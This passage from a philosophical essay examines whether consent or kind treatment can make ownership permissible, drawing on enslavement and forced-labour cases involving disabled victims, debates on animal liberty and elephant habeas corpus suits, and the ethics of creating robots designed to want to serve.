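The best-known modern ruling on consent to enslavement concerns crimes committed during the war in Bosnia. Serb forces took the town of Foča in 1992, and soldiers held Muslim women and girls in houses and flats and raped them there. In 2001, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, convicted Dragoljub Kunarac and Radomir Kovac of enslavement and rape, and Zoran Vukovic of rape and torture. It sentenced them to 28, 20 and 12 years in prison respectively.

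The trial judges defined enslavement as intentionally exercising any or all of an owner's powers over a person, which closely follows the 1926 definition of slavery. On appeal, the defence argued that the women's failure to resist, or to make their lack of consent clear throughout, was a sign of consent. Kunarac added that one of them had asked to stay in the house where he was accused of enslaving her. By his own account, the man whose house it was had offered her safety there and told her that other men would rape her if she left.

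In ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dragoljub Kunarac, Radomir Kovac and Zoran Vukovic* (2002), the appeal judges rejected the argument about resistance and held that the prosecution does not have to prove a lack of consent, because enslavement "flows from claimed rights of ownership". Consent can still matter as evidence of whether the accused exercised an owner's powers. For example, if a lodger stays because she likes the house and could move out tomorrow, that suggests her landlord isn't exercising an owner's powers over her.

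The judges added that if circumstances make it impossible to express consent, a court may presume there was none. They were thinking of captivity rather than disability, but by the same reasoning a court could presume that Elsa had not agreed to belong to her owner.

In the same judgment, the tribunal defined rape as sexual penetration without the victim's consent. For rape, then, the prosecution does have to prove that consent was absent, though it can do so by showing that the victim was in captivity. Consent distinguishes ordinary sex from rape, but the tribunal did not think it made owning a person acceptable.

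Treating slaves kindly is no defence either. The appeal judges quoted a 1947 judgment against Oswald Pohl and other SS officials, whose office had run the Nazi concentration camps: "There is no such thing as benevolent slavery." The quoted passage rules out the excuse that the slaves were well fed. But it describes slaves as people deprived of freedom "by forceful restraint", and their labour as compulsory, so it doesn't clearly address a slave whom nobody has to restrain.

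The tribunal was less certain about powers that an owner never uses. The trial judges thought that the mere ability to buy, sell or inherit a person was not enough for enslavement, though an actual sale could be evidence of it. The appeal judges left the point undecided because neither side had argued it. Pettit holds that an unused power is enough for domination, but a criminal court would probably want evidence of what the owner had done, and would consider factors the tribunal listed, such as control of movement, psychological control, measures to prevent escape, and forced labour.

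Trial judges in a case about the civil war in Sierra Leone followed the same rule, holding that the prosecution need not prove a lack of consent to enslavement. Case Matrix Network quotes the case in a guide to international crimes.

### When consent is no defence

The United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000) deals with people who recruit, move or receive others in order to exploit them. Under article 3, trafficking an adult has three parts:

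- The trafficker does something to the victim, such as recruiting, transporting, harbouring or receiving her.
- He does it by certain means, including force, deception, abuse of a position of vulnerability, or paying somebody who has control over her to get that person's consent.
- His purpose is exploitation, which includes forced labour and slavery.

If the trafficker used any of these means, the victim's consent to the exploitation is irrelevant. Recruiting or receiving a child, whom the Protocol defines as anyone under eighteen, for exploitation is trafficking even if nobody used force, deception or any of the other means. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) warns investigators that people who enter exploitative situations voluntarily and seem to consent may still be victims.

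The rule about payments applies to the owner's claim that somebody else can consent for Elsa. If he pays her guardian to hand her over so that he can exploit her, the payment is one of the means that make her transfer trafficking, and it doesn't give him permission.

But Elsa is an adult, so the stricter rule for children doesn't protect her, even if she understands less than a six-year-old. A prosecutor would have to prove one of the listed means, and if nobody had paid for her or lied to her, the obvious one would be abuse of her vulnerability. Extending the children's rule to every adult with a disability would ignore the choices of the many who can make their own decisions about work. The Protocol doesn't cover Peter, who freely asked his neighbour to own him, because the neighbour used none of the listed means.

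In England and Wales, section 1 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 makes it a crime to hold someone in slavery or servitude, or to require forced or compulsory labour, if the accused knows or ought to know that they are doing so. A court may consider anything about the victim's circumstances that could make the victim more vulnerable than other people, such as age, family relationships or mental illness. The court can find that the crime took place even if the victim, whether an adult or a child, consented.

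Under the Act, a defendant can't end the inquiry by showing that the worker agreed to the work, but the jury can still consider that agreement along with the other evidence. The jury may need to know why the worker agreed, because forced labour is by definition involuntary.

A recent English case involved a woman with a learning disability who moved into Amanda Wixon's house in Gloucestershire in 1995, aged sixteen, and stayed until 2021. Padgett reports in *Mother-of-ten who kept teenage girl as slave for 25 years is jailed* that a jury found Wixon guilty of false imprisonment, two counts of requiring forced labour and four of assault. In March 2026 a judge sentenced her to thirteen years in prison.

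According to The Straits Times' *British mother jailed for keeping woman as ‘house slave’ for 25 years*, the woman's foster mother said that she barely understood the abuse she had suffered. Yet the woman called her captor, Wixon, "The Witch" and broke down when she met her by chance in a supermarket. A person can fail to understand abuse and still strongly oppose it. But the jury heard about beatings and missing teeth, so we can't infer from the case how a court would treat a kinder captor.

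### Two men on a dairy farm

The Kunarac judges examined what the captors had done, and the U.S. Supreme Court examined how the employers had made two men work in *United States v. Kozminski* (1988).

Robert Fulmer and Louis Molitoris had IQs of 67 and 60. They were in their sixties during the period the charges covered, but responded to authority much as a child of eight to ten would. Margarethe Kozminski picked up Fulmer in 1967 as he was walking down a road in Michigan, and left a note telling Fulmer's employer, a farmer, that he had gone. Her husband Ike found Molitoris living on the streets of Ann Arbor in the early 1970s. Molitoris had spent several years in a state mental hospital.

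The prosecution presented evidence that the two men worked on the Kozminskis' dairy farm seven days a week, often for seventeen hours a day. They were paid $15 a week at first and later nothing. The family hit and insulted them for failing to do their work, gave them poor food and housing, and told them not to leave. When the men did leave, someone brought them back. The Kozminskis' son John once threatened to have Molitoris put in an institution.

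Much of the control was less direct. The Kozminskis told the men's relatives that the men didn't want to see them, and told the men that their relatives weren't interested. They told neighbours that the men were wards of the state. After a bull gored one of the men, they refused to let him see a doctor. The men asked people to help them leave, and in 1983 a herdsman told county officials, who moved them to an adult foster home.

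Prosecutors charged the family with holding the men in "involuntary servitude", a phrase from the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. The prosecutors conceded that the Kozminskis had not held the men by force, but called them "psychological hostages". The trial judge told the jury that any means of compulsion could be enough if it would make a person in the men's position believe he had no choice but to stay. The jury convicted all three Kozminskis, John only of conspiracy, and the judge put them on probation for two years. He also fined Ike $20,000 and ordered him to pay each man about $6,190.

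An appeal court ordered a new trial, holding that servitude requires force or legal threats, except that fraud or deceit could be enough if the victim was a child, an immigrant or mentally incompetent. The Supreme Court agreed to a new trial but rejected the exception. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that involuntary servitude means making someone work by using or threatening physical restraint, physical injury or legal coercion.

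O'Connor gave several reasons. The court's earlier decisions had all involved physical or legal coercion. A broader definition of the crime might cover a parent who gets an adult son to work in the family business by threatening to withdraw affection, or a religious leader whose followers work for nothing. If guilt depended on the victim's state of mind, people would not know in advance what the law forbade. She also applied the principle that judges should interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

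For O'Connor, the men's disabilities could help show that a threat had compelled them to work, but there still had to be a threat. A threat that would not frighten most adults might compel a vulnerable person. For example, a child might stay if his only other choice was to walk home through a strange area in the dark, and a man like Molitoris might believe a threat to put him in an institution. She thought there was enough evidence of real threats and force for a properly instructed jury to convict.

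### The other justices

Justice William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, agreed that the jury needed new instructions but thought the majority's definition too narrow. He pointed out that isolation, exhaustion and lies can break a person's resistance as effectively as a beating. The modern law drew partly on an older one that Congress passed to stop men from bringing Italian boys to American cities and making them beg. Many of these boys had no family in the country and nowhere to go, so their masters could control them without beatings.

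Brennan would have counted any form of coercion that reduced the victim to a condition like that of slaves before the Civil War. His signs of this condition were complete domination of the victim's life, harsh living and working conditions, and a lack of pay or personal freedom. O'Connor answered that deciding which conditions are "slavelike" was a value judgement for Congress. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Harry Blackmun, wanted juries to consider all the circumstances of each case. He thought the Kozminskis had been "fairly convicted", but accepted that they needed a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly let the jury hear an expert witness.

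Brennan's list of signs is close to a description of ownership, but even he required that the employer coerce the victim or make the victim incapable of rational choice. Elsa's owner did not coerce her, and she was already incapable of rational choice when he met her. Stevens thought the prosecution had to prove that the victims had not voluntarily accepted the terms of their existence. The trial judge's instructions were the broadest of all, but they still required jurors to find that the employers' improper conduct was a necessary cause of the men's decision to stay. Even under those instructions, Marta's owner would have a defence if she would have stayed without any improper conduct.

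Any crime that consists of overcoming somebody's will has a serious weakness. An employer can avoid the charge by choosing people who are unlikely to resist, or by raising them not to, and the better he does this, the less evidence there will be against him. A crime based on ownership or exploitation doesn't have this weakness, because the prosecutor can point to what the employer took from them and how he controlled them.

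Congress widened the law in the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, observing that the Kozminski ruling left out conduct that could have the same purpose and effect as physical or legal coercion. The Act created a new crime of forced labour, which includes getting someone to work through a scheme intended to make her believe that she or somebody else would suffer serious harm if she did not work. In 2008 Congress specified that serious harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The harm must be bad enough to make a reasonable person of the same background and in the same circumstances keep working, a test much like the one the Michigan judge had given his jury.

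The new crime would probably cover much of what happened on the Kozminskis' farm. But it still depends on fear of harm or abuse of the law, so it wouldn't cover someone who folds towels all day because she enjoys it.

### The turkey plant in Iowa

Another American case succeeded without a slavery charge. Henry's Turkey Service, a Texas company, supplied men with intellectual disabilities to a processing plant in Iowa, where they gutted turkeys. According to EEOC's *Jury Awards $240 Million for Long-Term Abuse of Workers with Intellectual Disabilities* (2013), the company paid each man $65 a month. Its staff hit and kicked the men, restricted their movements, housed them badly and neglected their medical care. This lasted for about twenty years, until the operation closed in 2009.

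The EEOC, the US agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, sued the company for discriminating against 32 men because of their disabilities. It presented evidence that their disabilities made them vulnerable and left them unaware of how far the company was denying them their rights. In 2012 a judge ordered the company to pay $1.3 million in lost wages, because workers without disabilities earned $11 or $12 an hour for similar work. The judge could compare the men's pay with the usual wage, so the EEOC did not have to prove that they wanted more money or that threats had kept them at the plant.

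In May 2013 a jury awarded each man $7.5 million for the abuse, or $240 million in all. But federal law limits such damages by employer size. According to the Gazette, the limit was $50,000 a man because the company had at most a hundred employees. This reduced the award to $1.6 million, and even that was hard to collect. EEOC's *Henry's Turkey Service, Heirs Must Turn over Almost $600,000* (2015) describes a land deal that a judge called an intentional scheme to keep money from the government's collectors. By then the authorities had secured a little over $850,000 for the men.

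Nobody in Iowa faced state criminal charges over the men's treatment. Consumerist's *Turkey Plant Ordered To Pay Mentally Disabled Workers $240M* (2013) quotes a spokesman for the state's Attorney General, who said prosecutors felt they could not meet the high criminal burden of proof. The civil case was easier to prove, and it protected men who did not know what their employer owed them. But it treated the wrong mainly as discrimination, so a different lawsuit would have been needed against an employer who exploited every worker equally.

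### "I can leave whenever I want"

A broad definition of slavery is of little use if officials take a victim's words at face value. In *I.C. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights case, the applicant was a woman with an intellectual disability who had been in state care all her life. In 2011 a Moldovan court removed her legal capacity, based on a report that she could not understand or control her actions. Two years later, a couple took her from a state asylum to live on their farm. The asylum kept on file her request to go and a handwritten note agreeing to a month's holiday, even though the Moldovan court had found her unable to understand what she was doing.

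She stayed for more than five years. By her account, she worked from four in the morning until dark and received a little money a few times, and the farmer raped her repeatedly. She complained to the police in 2018. According to the officer's handwritten record, she said that the farmer was not holding her by force and that she could leave whenever she wanted. Four months later, with a lawyer and a psychologist present, she gave a much fuller account. She said she had left the farm several times, and had once spent four days in a train wagon without food, but had gone back because she cared about another worker there and had nowhere else to go.

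The Moldovan court rejected her account. Strasbourg Observers (2025) notes that the court dismissed psychological reports in her favour and relied on people who worked at the farm and on the local social worker. The European Court found that Moldova had failed to protect her from trafficking and servitude and had not investigated properly. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning the Republic of Moldova* (2025) says that the authorities had a discriminatory attitude towards her as a woman with an intellectual disability. The ruling concerned the state's duties, so it did not convict the couple.

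Her statement to the police may have been true in a narrow sense, because the gate may well have been open. The men on the Kozminskis' farm could also sometimes walk off it. But the police needed to ask what would happen to her if she left and whether she had anywhere to go.

### Why the legal rules don't settle the moral question

Under the Kunarac rule, a person can be guilty of enslaving someone whose lack of consent nobody has proved. This fits the desire-independence claim, but there are also good practical reasons for the rule that hold even if real consent would make slavery permissible. Prosecutors can rarely prove what a captive was thinking years earlier. If they had to, defence lawyers would question her about every day on which she did not run away, and slaveholders would collect signed statements of consent. Similarly, a driver who goes through a red light on an empty road breaks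 the law even if he endangers nobody, because a rule with an exception for safe drivers would be very hard to enforce. Someone who agrees with Nozick about Peter could therefore still support the Kunarac rule.

O'Connor thought that a criminal law should give people fair warning and that Congress should decide how far it extends. She did not claim that it is morally acceptable to manipulate vulnerable men into working for nothing. A moral critic of the Kozminskis isn't proposing to imprison them, so she doesn't have to give them fair warning in the same way.

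These cases support Hare's doubts about masters who claim that their slaves are happy. The accused often pointed to a victim who had stayed, agreed or failed to resist, but the court usually heard evidence of violence or neglect as well. So none of these courts had to decide the case that the no-loss defence describes, in which a kind owner keeps someone like Elsa in comfort and frustrates none of her wishes. Even the judges in the Pohl case, who declared that benevolent slavery does not exist, were trying men who had run concentration camps.

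## Are animals with no idea of freedom wronged by being owned?

None of those court cases involved a kind owner, but good riding stables have them. A horse there may have plenty of food, a dry stall and the company of other horses, and have no idea that its owner can sell it, hire it out or leave it to someone in his will. If he keeps it healthy and happy, premise 1 of the no-loss defence implies that he does not wrong it. Justice Everywhere's *Free as a Bird?* points out that anyone who thinks freedom matters to animals only because it affects their welfare has to accept that conclusion.

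### The show-jumper and the gymnast

Cochrane agrees, at least about most animals. He imagines one person who breeds, raises and trains a horse for show-jumping, and another who does the same with a human being to produce an excellent gymnast. He thinks the second trainer obviously harms the gymnast by forcing a way of life on her when she could have made her own plans. The horse could never have planned a life, so it is unclear what it loses when somebody else plans one for it. A rider who beats the horse harms it by making it suffer, not by taking its liberty.

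Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Liberty is good in itself only for a being that can frame, revise and pursue its own conception of a good life.
2. To do this, a being must be able to think about its desires and change them, and most animals can't.
3. So liberty is good for most animals only when it brings them something else, such as relief from pain or boredom.
4. So keeping and using these animals is wrong only when it causes suffering or some other harm.

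The last step assumes that keeping an animal can't be wrong unless it harms the animal. Pettit and Ripstein deny the equivalent claim about human beings, so a critic could accept everything Cochrane says about animals' interests and still reject his conclusion about how people may treat them.

That conclusion would still require many owners to treat their animals differently. A hen in a cramped cage has a strong interest in getting out, if only because the cage makes her miserable, and Cochrane thinks close confinement always harms animals that need a lot of space, such as elephants and polar bears. Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, notes that Cochrane also thinks animals have rights not to suffer and not to be killed, and that he opposes most animal experiments and most farming of animals for food. According to Schmidt, the political theorist Robert Garner objected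 that a right not to suffer would by itself go a long way towards abolishing the use of animals. If Garner is right, the dispute about liberty matters mainly for animals whose owners already treat them well.

Cochrane is unsure about great apes, whales and dolphins. Some of them have learned to communicate with signs, but a chimpanzee could sign that it wants a banana without thinking about that want. Regret would be better evidence, since it involves judging one's own past actions, and there are anecdotes of gorillas expressing it. But some experiments suggest that even great apes can't hold back or modify their immediate desires. Cochrane wants states to ban zoos, marine parks and laboratories from keeping these animals, in case captivity harms them even when they are well cared for.

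### Choosing without a life plan

Tom Regan, an American philosopher of animal rights, thought there was a simpler kind of autonomy, which a being has if it has preferences and can act to satisfy them. A cat that scratches at the door to go out has this "preference autonomy". If the ability to plan a life makes liberty good for humans, perhaps preference autonomy makes liberty good for cats.

Cochrane replies that animals don't always benefit from pursuing their desires, since many dogs would eat until they were ill. He adds that an animal doesn't need liberty to pursue its desires. A slave with a kindly master cannot choose and lead her own life, but a dog with a loving owner can go after food, comfort and company.

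This shows that a dog can have an owner and still act on its preferences, but not that the dog would lose nothing if its owner left it no choices. Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, imagines a horse called Florence, whose devoted ranger schedules every minute of her life to satisfy all her desires. She never decides when to eat, where to run or which horse to stand beside. In the wild she would have come to want particular things, such as a swim in a certain lake, but the ranger never gives her the chance to develop those desires. Florence has an excellent life on a theory that counts only satisfied desires. Wilcox thinks she is missing something, because he holds that any agent benefits from directing its own life, even if this makes it no happier.

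Wilcox therefore has to show that a being can determine the course of its life without being able to think about its life as a whole. He describes two people who get up each day and do whatever occurs to them, usually watching television or seeing friends. One could make a life plan but never has, and the other has an intellectual disability and couldn't. Wilcox finds it odd to say that only the first determines the course of her life when they spend their days in the same way. Cochrane could answer that the first might start to plan her life tomorrow, and that her liberty keeps this possibility open. But if she never does, it is hard to see why the possibility would make her choice of television programme valuable when the other person's isn't.

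Other philosophers base animals' interest in liberty on what is natural for their species. Paul Taylor argued that it is good for every living thing to be free to pursue its biological ends. Cochrane objects that being a good example of a stag is different from having a good life. Stags naturally fight over territory and mates, but a stag that suffers a life-threatening wound has not benefited from behaving naturally. Taylor's defenders could say that the stag benefits from being free to fight rather than from fighting. They would then need to explain why that freedom is good for a stag that would be better off without it.

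### What animals gain from control

Schmidt accepts for the sake of argument that liberty is only a means to other goods for animals. But he argues that owners still can't ignore liberty and supply those goods directly, because often nobody can list them in advance. In an example he borrows, two people want to teach. One could also become a lawyer or an accountant, while the other can only teach or do nothing. Both become teachers, but if they later tire of it, the first is much better off.

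Animals' wants also change as they age, and people can't ask them what they want. A rule about keeping cats indoors has to cover adventurous cats as well as lazy ones. Schmidt concludes that people should usually give animals more choice than they seem to need. He describes Tommy, a dog who lived on a street in Santiago. A family fed him and he often stayed with them, but he came and went as he pleased, visiting the neighbours and barking at passing cars.

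Schmidt also argues that animals suffer when they have no control over what happens to them. His evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. They strapped dogs into harnesses and gave them electric shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received comparable shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks in the harness. Each dog then had ten chances to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had lacked control failed at least nine times, compared with one dog in the third group and none of the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks.

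Since the first two groups received similar shocks, the difference between them probably came from control. But the experiment tested control over something painful, and a horse in a comfortable stable is not in pain. A study of giant pandas is closer to the horse's situation. Researchers compared pandas confined to an exhibit with pandas that could also move into a private enclosure. According to CU Boulder's *Making a political turn in the fight for animal rights* (2026), having the choice reduced the pandas' stress even if they mostly stayed in the exhibit.

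Dayton Martindale, a doctoral student in environmental studies, uses such findings against Cochrane in "Liberty, Equality, Animality" (2026). Another of his examples is contrafreeloading, in which an animal ignores a free bowl of food and performs a task to get the same food. Researchers have observed this in dogs, chickens and human children. He argues that acting on their own will matters to animals' well-being and gives them a strong interest in liberty, "whether instrumental or intrinsic".

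Martindale is right to leave open which kind of interest this is. Cochrane can say that liberty was useful to the animals as a means, since the pandas were less stressed and the chickens enjoyed the task. Measuring stress could not show that choice would still be good for an animal if it did not affect how the animal felt. We have to rely on a judgement like Wilcox's about Florence to conclude that. But the studies do show that a keeper who supplies every comfort may still be treating an animal badly by Cochrane's own standard.

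In *Liberty and valuing sentient life*, the philosopher John Hadley argues that widespread public concern about animal pain, and the way people ordinarily talk about it, can support the claim that animals have an intrinsic interest in liberty. This works only if ordinary attitudes are a good guide to what is valuable and people value liberty for its own sake. Cochrane had already questioned the second condition by pointing out that fewer people object to keeping pets than to keeping animals in cages. This suggests that people who object to cages may be objecting to suffering rather than confinement.

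An owner could accept most of these arguments and still keep the animal as property. He could open the stable door and let the horse choose its companions, but still sell it next year. Valéry Giroux, who holds that agency alone is enough for an interest in liberty, offers an argument against ownership itself. She understands liberty as the absence of interference or of domination, and an owner dominates even a horse he leaves alone.

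This argument succeeds against a considerate owner only if a power he never uses is bad for an animal that doesn't know he has it. Schmidt doubts this, asking why animals should care about their status. Giroux's supporters can answer that babies don't care about theirs either. Paez, in *A republic for all sentients*, argues that freedom from domination can benefit beings without free will. Magaña (2025) defends applying ideals of social equality to animals even though they may lack a sense of self-worth that a hierarchy could injure. If they are right, a contented horse could have a complaint about being property. But someone who believes that a complaint requires a worse life will ask, as with Elsa's harmless sale, how being owned makes the horse's life worse.

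### Elsa and the horse

Elsa can no more plan a life than a horse can. This is the basis of an argument from consistency:

1. If a horse's inability to plan its life makes it permissible to own the horse in comfort, then Elsa's inability makes it permissible to own her in comfort.
2. It is not permissible to own Elsa, however comfortable she is.
3. So a horse's inability to plan its life does not make it permissible to own the horse.

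Cochrane raised this problem himself in 2009. He answered that babies and people with severe mental disabilities have other important interests, such as avoiding pain and staying alive. He noted that people already interfere with them all the time, often for their own good. He allowed some uses of them, such as casting a baby in a play, though ordinarily not against the wishes and interests of the parents or guardians. But he ruled out enslaving them, because that would harm them immediately or in the future.

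This answer works well for babies, since a slave child will probably grow up to want a life of her own. It is less convincing for Elsa, who has no such future and whose owner treats her well. Appealing to her guardians' wishes doesn't help much either, because her owner may be her only guardian. Cochrane could sensibly say that nobody should have an owner's powers over someone who can't report abuse, but that reasoning would also apply to owning horses, since they can't report abuse either.

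A defender of horse-owning could instead reject the first step by finding a relevant difference between Elsa and the horse. One difference is that people often underestimate what disabled adults understand. A law that allowed people to own only the adults who understood least would put many others at risk of being owned by mistake, and there is no similar risk of mistaking a horse that can run its own life for one that can't. This is an excellent reason to forbid owning any human being. But a ban made for this reason protects Elsa for the sake of other people, so it doesn't explain how her owner wrongs her.

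Another suggested difference is that Elsa belongs to a human community and is somebody's daughter, which may explain why other humans have special duties to her. But if her parents were dead and she had never lived among people who cared about her, most people would think it even more important to protect her, so her actual relationships can't be the whole explanation. A defender could appeal to her species alone, but would then need to say why species matters when the two beings have the same relevant abilities.

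Wilcox uses the comparison to defend everyday choices rather than to attack ownership. One of his examples is James, a severely autistic man who enjoys Jenga but sometimes decides to sit alone. James has learned from childhood to do as he is told, and wants to do so. If his support worker told him to play, he would enjoy the afternoon more. Wilcox thinks she still shouldn't tell him to, because how James spends the afternoon is up to him. Wilcox notes that the Mental Capacity Act also protects such choices. He accepts that carers may stop people like James from seriously harming themselves, and he would limit animals' choices in a similar way.

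If we treated the horse as we think we should treat Elsa, we would not have to turn it loose. It would have a guardian, who could keep it in a field, restrain it for the vet and move it when the move was good for it. But the guardian could not sell it just to raise money for himself. The consistency argument therefore counts more against an owner's powers than against keeping animals. Someone who is sure enough that people may own horses could reverse the argument and conclude that they may own Elsa. The reversed argument is just as valid, but most people are much more confident that nobody may own Elsa than that people may own horses.

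### Animals as legal property

Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, thinks the law cannot protect animals properly while it classes them as property. In *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995), he argued that welfare laws weigh an animal's interests against its owner's, and that the owner nearly always wins because courts presume people may decide how to use what they own. He has made a similar point about laws meant to protect slaves from cruelty. In his view, animals have a right not to be property, which requires people to stop using them altogether, even as pets. He thinks people should care for the domesticated animals that already exist but stop breeding more.

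Francione's claim about welfare laws depends on how well such laws can work. The Animal Welfare Act that took effect in England and Wales in 2007 requires owners to provide suitable housing and a chance to behave normally, so the law can place substantial duties on owners without abolishing ownership. But the Act still allows an owner to sell a healthy dog or have it humanely killed. The right not to be property that Francione defends would forbid this treatment even if the law prevented all suffering, but he must then explain why a dog that never suffers should have that right. *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* offers a less drastic alternative, in which people stop dominating animals but continue to live and cooperate with them.

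In 2011 the animal rights organisation PETA sued the marine park company SeaWorld on behalf of Tilikum and four other orcas, arguing that their captivity was slavery under the Thirteenth Amendment. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2012. He ruled that the amendment applies only to persons, so he did not have to decide whether captivity wronged the orcas.

Later cases have relied on habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court makes someone justify holding a prisoner. In 2022 New York's highest court voted five to two against applying it to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The Swaddle's *A Zoo Elephant Named ‘Happy’ Is Not a Legal Person* quotes two of the majority's reasons. Her lawyers wanted to move her to a sanctuary rather than release her, which the majority took as an admission that she had no right to liberty. The majority also feared that a ruling in her favour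 would call pet ownership and the use of service animals into question.

The first reason is weak. When a court moves a child from cruel parents to another home, that doesn't imply she had no right to leave the first one. The second is a reason for caution, but Francione would welcome the consequence the judges feared. Two judges dissented. Rowan Wilson pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus to free slaves whom the law treated as property, and Jenny Rivera argued that captivity prevented Happy from living as an autonomous elephant.

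In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a similar petition for five elephants. Merrill's *Elephants denied ‘personhood’ must sue to leave Colorado zoo* quotes its ruling that the state's habeas corpus law covers only humans, "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated" other animals may be. A Los Angeles court ruled the same way on two elephants, Billy and Tina, after the zoo had moved them to Tulsa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026). In January 2026 a Pennsylvania judge went further and issued a habeas corpus order for five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo. WPXI's *Court orders advance animal rights group’s lawsuit against Pittsburgh Zoo* reports that she also set a hearing on the zoo's request to dismiss the case, so the order did not free them.

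The Hawaii Supreme Court heard arguments about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, on 9 November 2026. Their lawyer stressed elephants' self-awareness, empathy and long memories. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* reports that Justice Sabrina McKenna worried that similar requests could flood the courts. Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* (2026) reports that she asked whether the protection might extend to octopuses, reptiles and insects. Justice Todd Eddins asked whether an intelligent alien in human captivity could use the same legal procedure. His question is a good test of a rule that protects only humans, since an alien could understand and demand freedom.

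The elephants' lawyers emphasise the animals' intelligence, and so come close to accepting Cochrane's requirement and arguing that elephants meet it. A win on that basis would do little for a horse. Yet on Cochrane's view the elephants have a serious complaint even if they don't meet the requirement. According to WTOP News' *Should Animals Have Human Rights?* (2026), they share about an acre and a half, while wild elephants may walk ten miles in a day. A legislature could act on that complaint without deciding whether an elephant is a person or whether anyone may own one.

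### The power to run a pet's life

Richard Healey and Angie Pepper argue in *Pets, power, and legitimacy* that the problem would remain even if the law stopped treating pets as property. A dog's keepers would still decide what it eats, when it goes out, whether it breeds and sometimes when it dies. Healey and Pepper claim that pets have three complaints about this power.

Healey and Pepper hold that great power over another being is legitimate only if that being's own interests justify it. A person may want a dog for company, or to teach her children about love and death, but these benefits to her can't help justify her power over the dog. One could reply that a dog needs somebody to look after it. Healey and Pepper answer with the example of Anna, who pushes a child into a pond because she enjoys giving orders and knows that only she can direct the rescue. The bystanders must obey her to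 save the child, but Anna can't claim that her power is legitimate, because she created the emergency.

Healey and Pepper compare pet owners to men in the early nineteenth century, who had not invented their legal power over women but were still partly responsible for keeping it going. Pet owners may feel more like bystanders, since they did not domesticate the dog. Healey and Pepper accept that people often have a duty to look after animals that already depend on them, but they object to an institution that keeps producing such animals.

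The second complaint is that pets have too little control over their lives. Healey and Pepper reply to Cochrane that even humans value control for reasons unrelated to life plans. If an adult wants a third chocolate bar, others shouldn't stop her, even though eating it is probably bad for her and expresses no deep commitment. They say this is because control over one's own body and experiences is valuable, and they think it is valuable for animals too. Cochrane could point out that a parent may take the chocolate from a six-year-old, so the ability to reflect seems to matter. But the parent needs a reason, such as the child's health. If the parent took it only to show who was in charge, the child would have a fair complaint.

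The third complaint is that ownership puts pets at risk. Most pets depend on a single household for everything they need, and the household decides whether to provide it. A cruel owner may harm them, and so may a well-meaning one who misunderstands what they need. Healey and Pepper think it is wrong to impose this risk without a good reason based on the animals' own interests.

Parents have much the same power over children. Healey and Pepper reply that parents should prepare their children to manage without them, whereas people expect a pet to stay under their control for life. That difference doesn't distinguish pets from Elsa, who will always need someone to make decisions for her. Her guardian can say instead that nobody made her dependent in order to enjoy looking after her, which a dog breeder can't say about the puppies he sells.

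Two of the complaints appeal to an animal's interests, so evidence that a pet spaniel has plenty of choice and is in little danger would weaken them. The complaint about justification doesn't depend on such evidence. If Healey and Pepper are right about it, people can wrong the spaniel by claiming power over it for their own benefit, even if it has a very good life. People who keep a happy spaniel will find that hard to believe. Defenders of premise 1 reject this bolder version of the desire-independence claim.

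### Dogs that want to work

In Justice Everywhere, Pepper objects to animal labour by extending Ripstein's right to independence to animals. She argues that people who make animals work take over the animals' powers. She answers the possible objection that animals act on instinct, and so have no purposes of their own to override, by arguing that they solve problems, deceive one another and choose their companions. She also doubts that it matters whether an animal can choose what it wants.

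Some uses of an animal do not take over its powers in this way. A thirsty traveller who follows a herd of antelope to a river benefits from what the antelope know, but they would have gone there anyway. A farmer who trains a collie to circle sheep when he whistles gets it to do something it would not otherwise have done. If he trained it with threats, he clearly overrode its will.

The husky that loves pulling a sled is a harder case. The driver wants to reach the next village and the dog wants to run, so the journey satisfies both. Pepper thinks that using the dog's powers can be domination even if it goes along gladly, because people have usually bred and trained it to be willing. But while a trainer changes what an existing dog wants, a breeder who selects for a love of pulling does not override the resulting puppy's wishes, because it never had any others.

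## Is it wrong to make a being that wants to serve?

People bred labradors to love fetching. Suppose people could make a much cleverer being in the same way, one that understood what freedom was and wanted only to serve. This willing servant is a harder test of the desire-independence claim than Marta is. An opponent of slavery can say that Marta would probably have wanted to run her own life if she had grown up free, but can't say the same of the servant, because it was bred to want to serve.

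Philosophers mostly discuss the question through genetically engineered people and artificial minds, and they assume that the artificial minds would have moral status, meaning that they would matter for their own sake. Nobody knows whether any machine could have moral status. People can't wrong a machine that lacks it, so the arguments for and against making artificial servants apply only if that assumption is true.

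### The clever labrador

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends making robots that are as intelligent as people and want, by design, to do jobs that people find unpleasant. He counts these robots as persons, because he thinks moral worth doesn't depend on what a being is made of. His positive case runs roughly as follows:

1. It isn't wrong to have a labrador fetch things, even though this serves us, because the dog loves fetching.
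2. If the dog became as intelligent as a person and still loved fetching, it still wouldn't obviously be wrong.
3. A robot that loves doing laundry is like this clever dog.
4. So it isn't obviously wrong to make such a robot and have it do the laundry.

Petersen supports the second step with the view that intelligence is something like adaptability in pursuing goals, which leaves open what the goals are. A robot might find our enjoyment of tea as strange as we find a passion for clean sheets. Anyone who pities the robot for its dull life may be imagining a human in its place.

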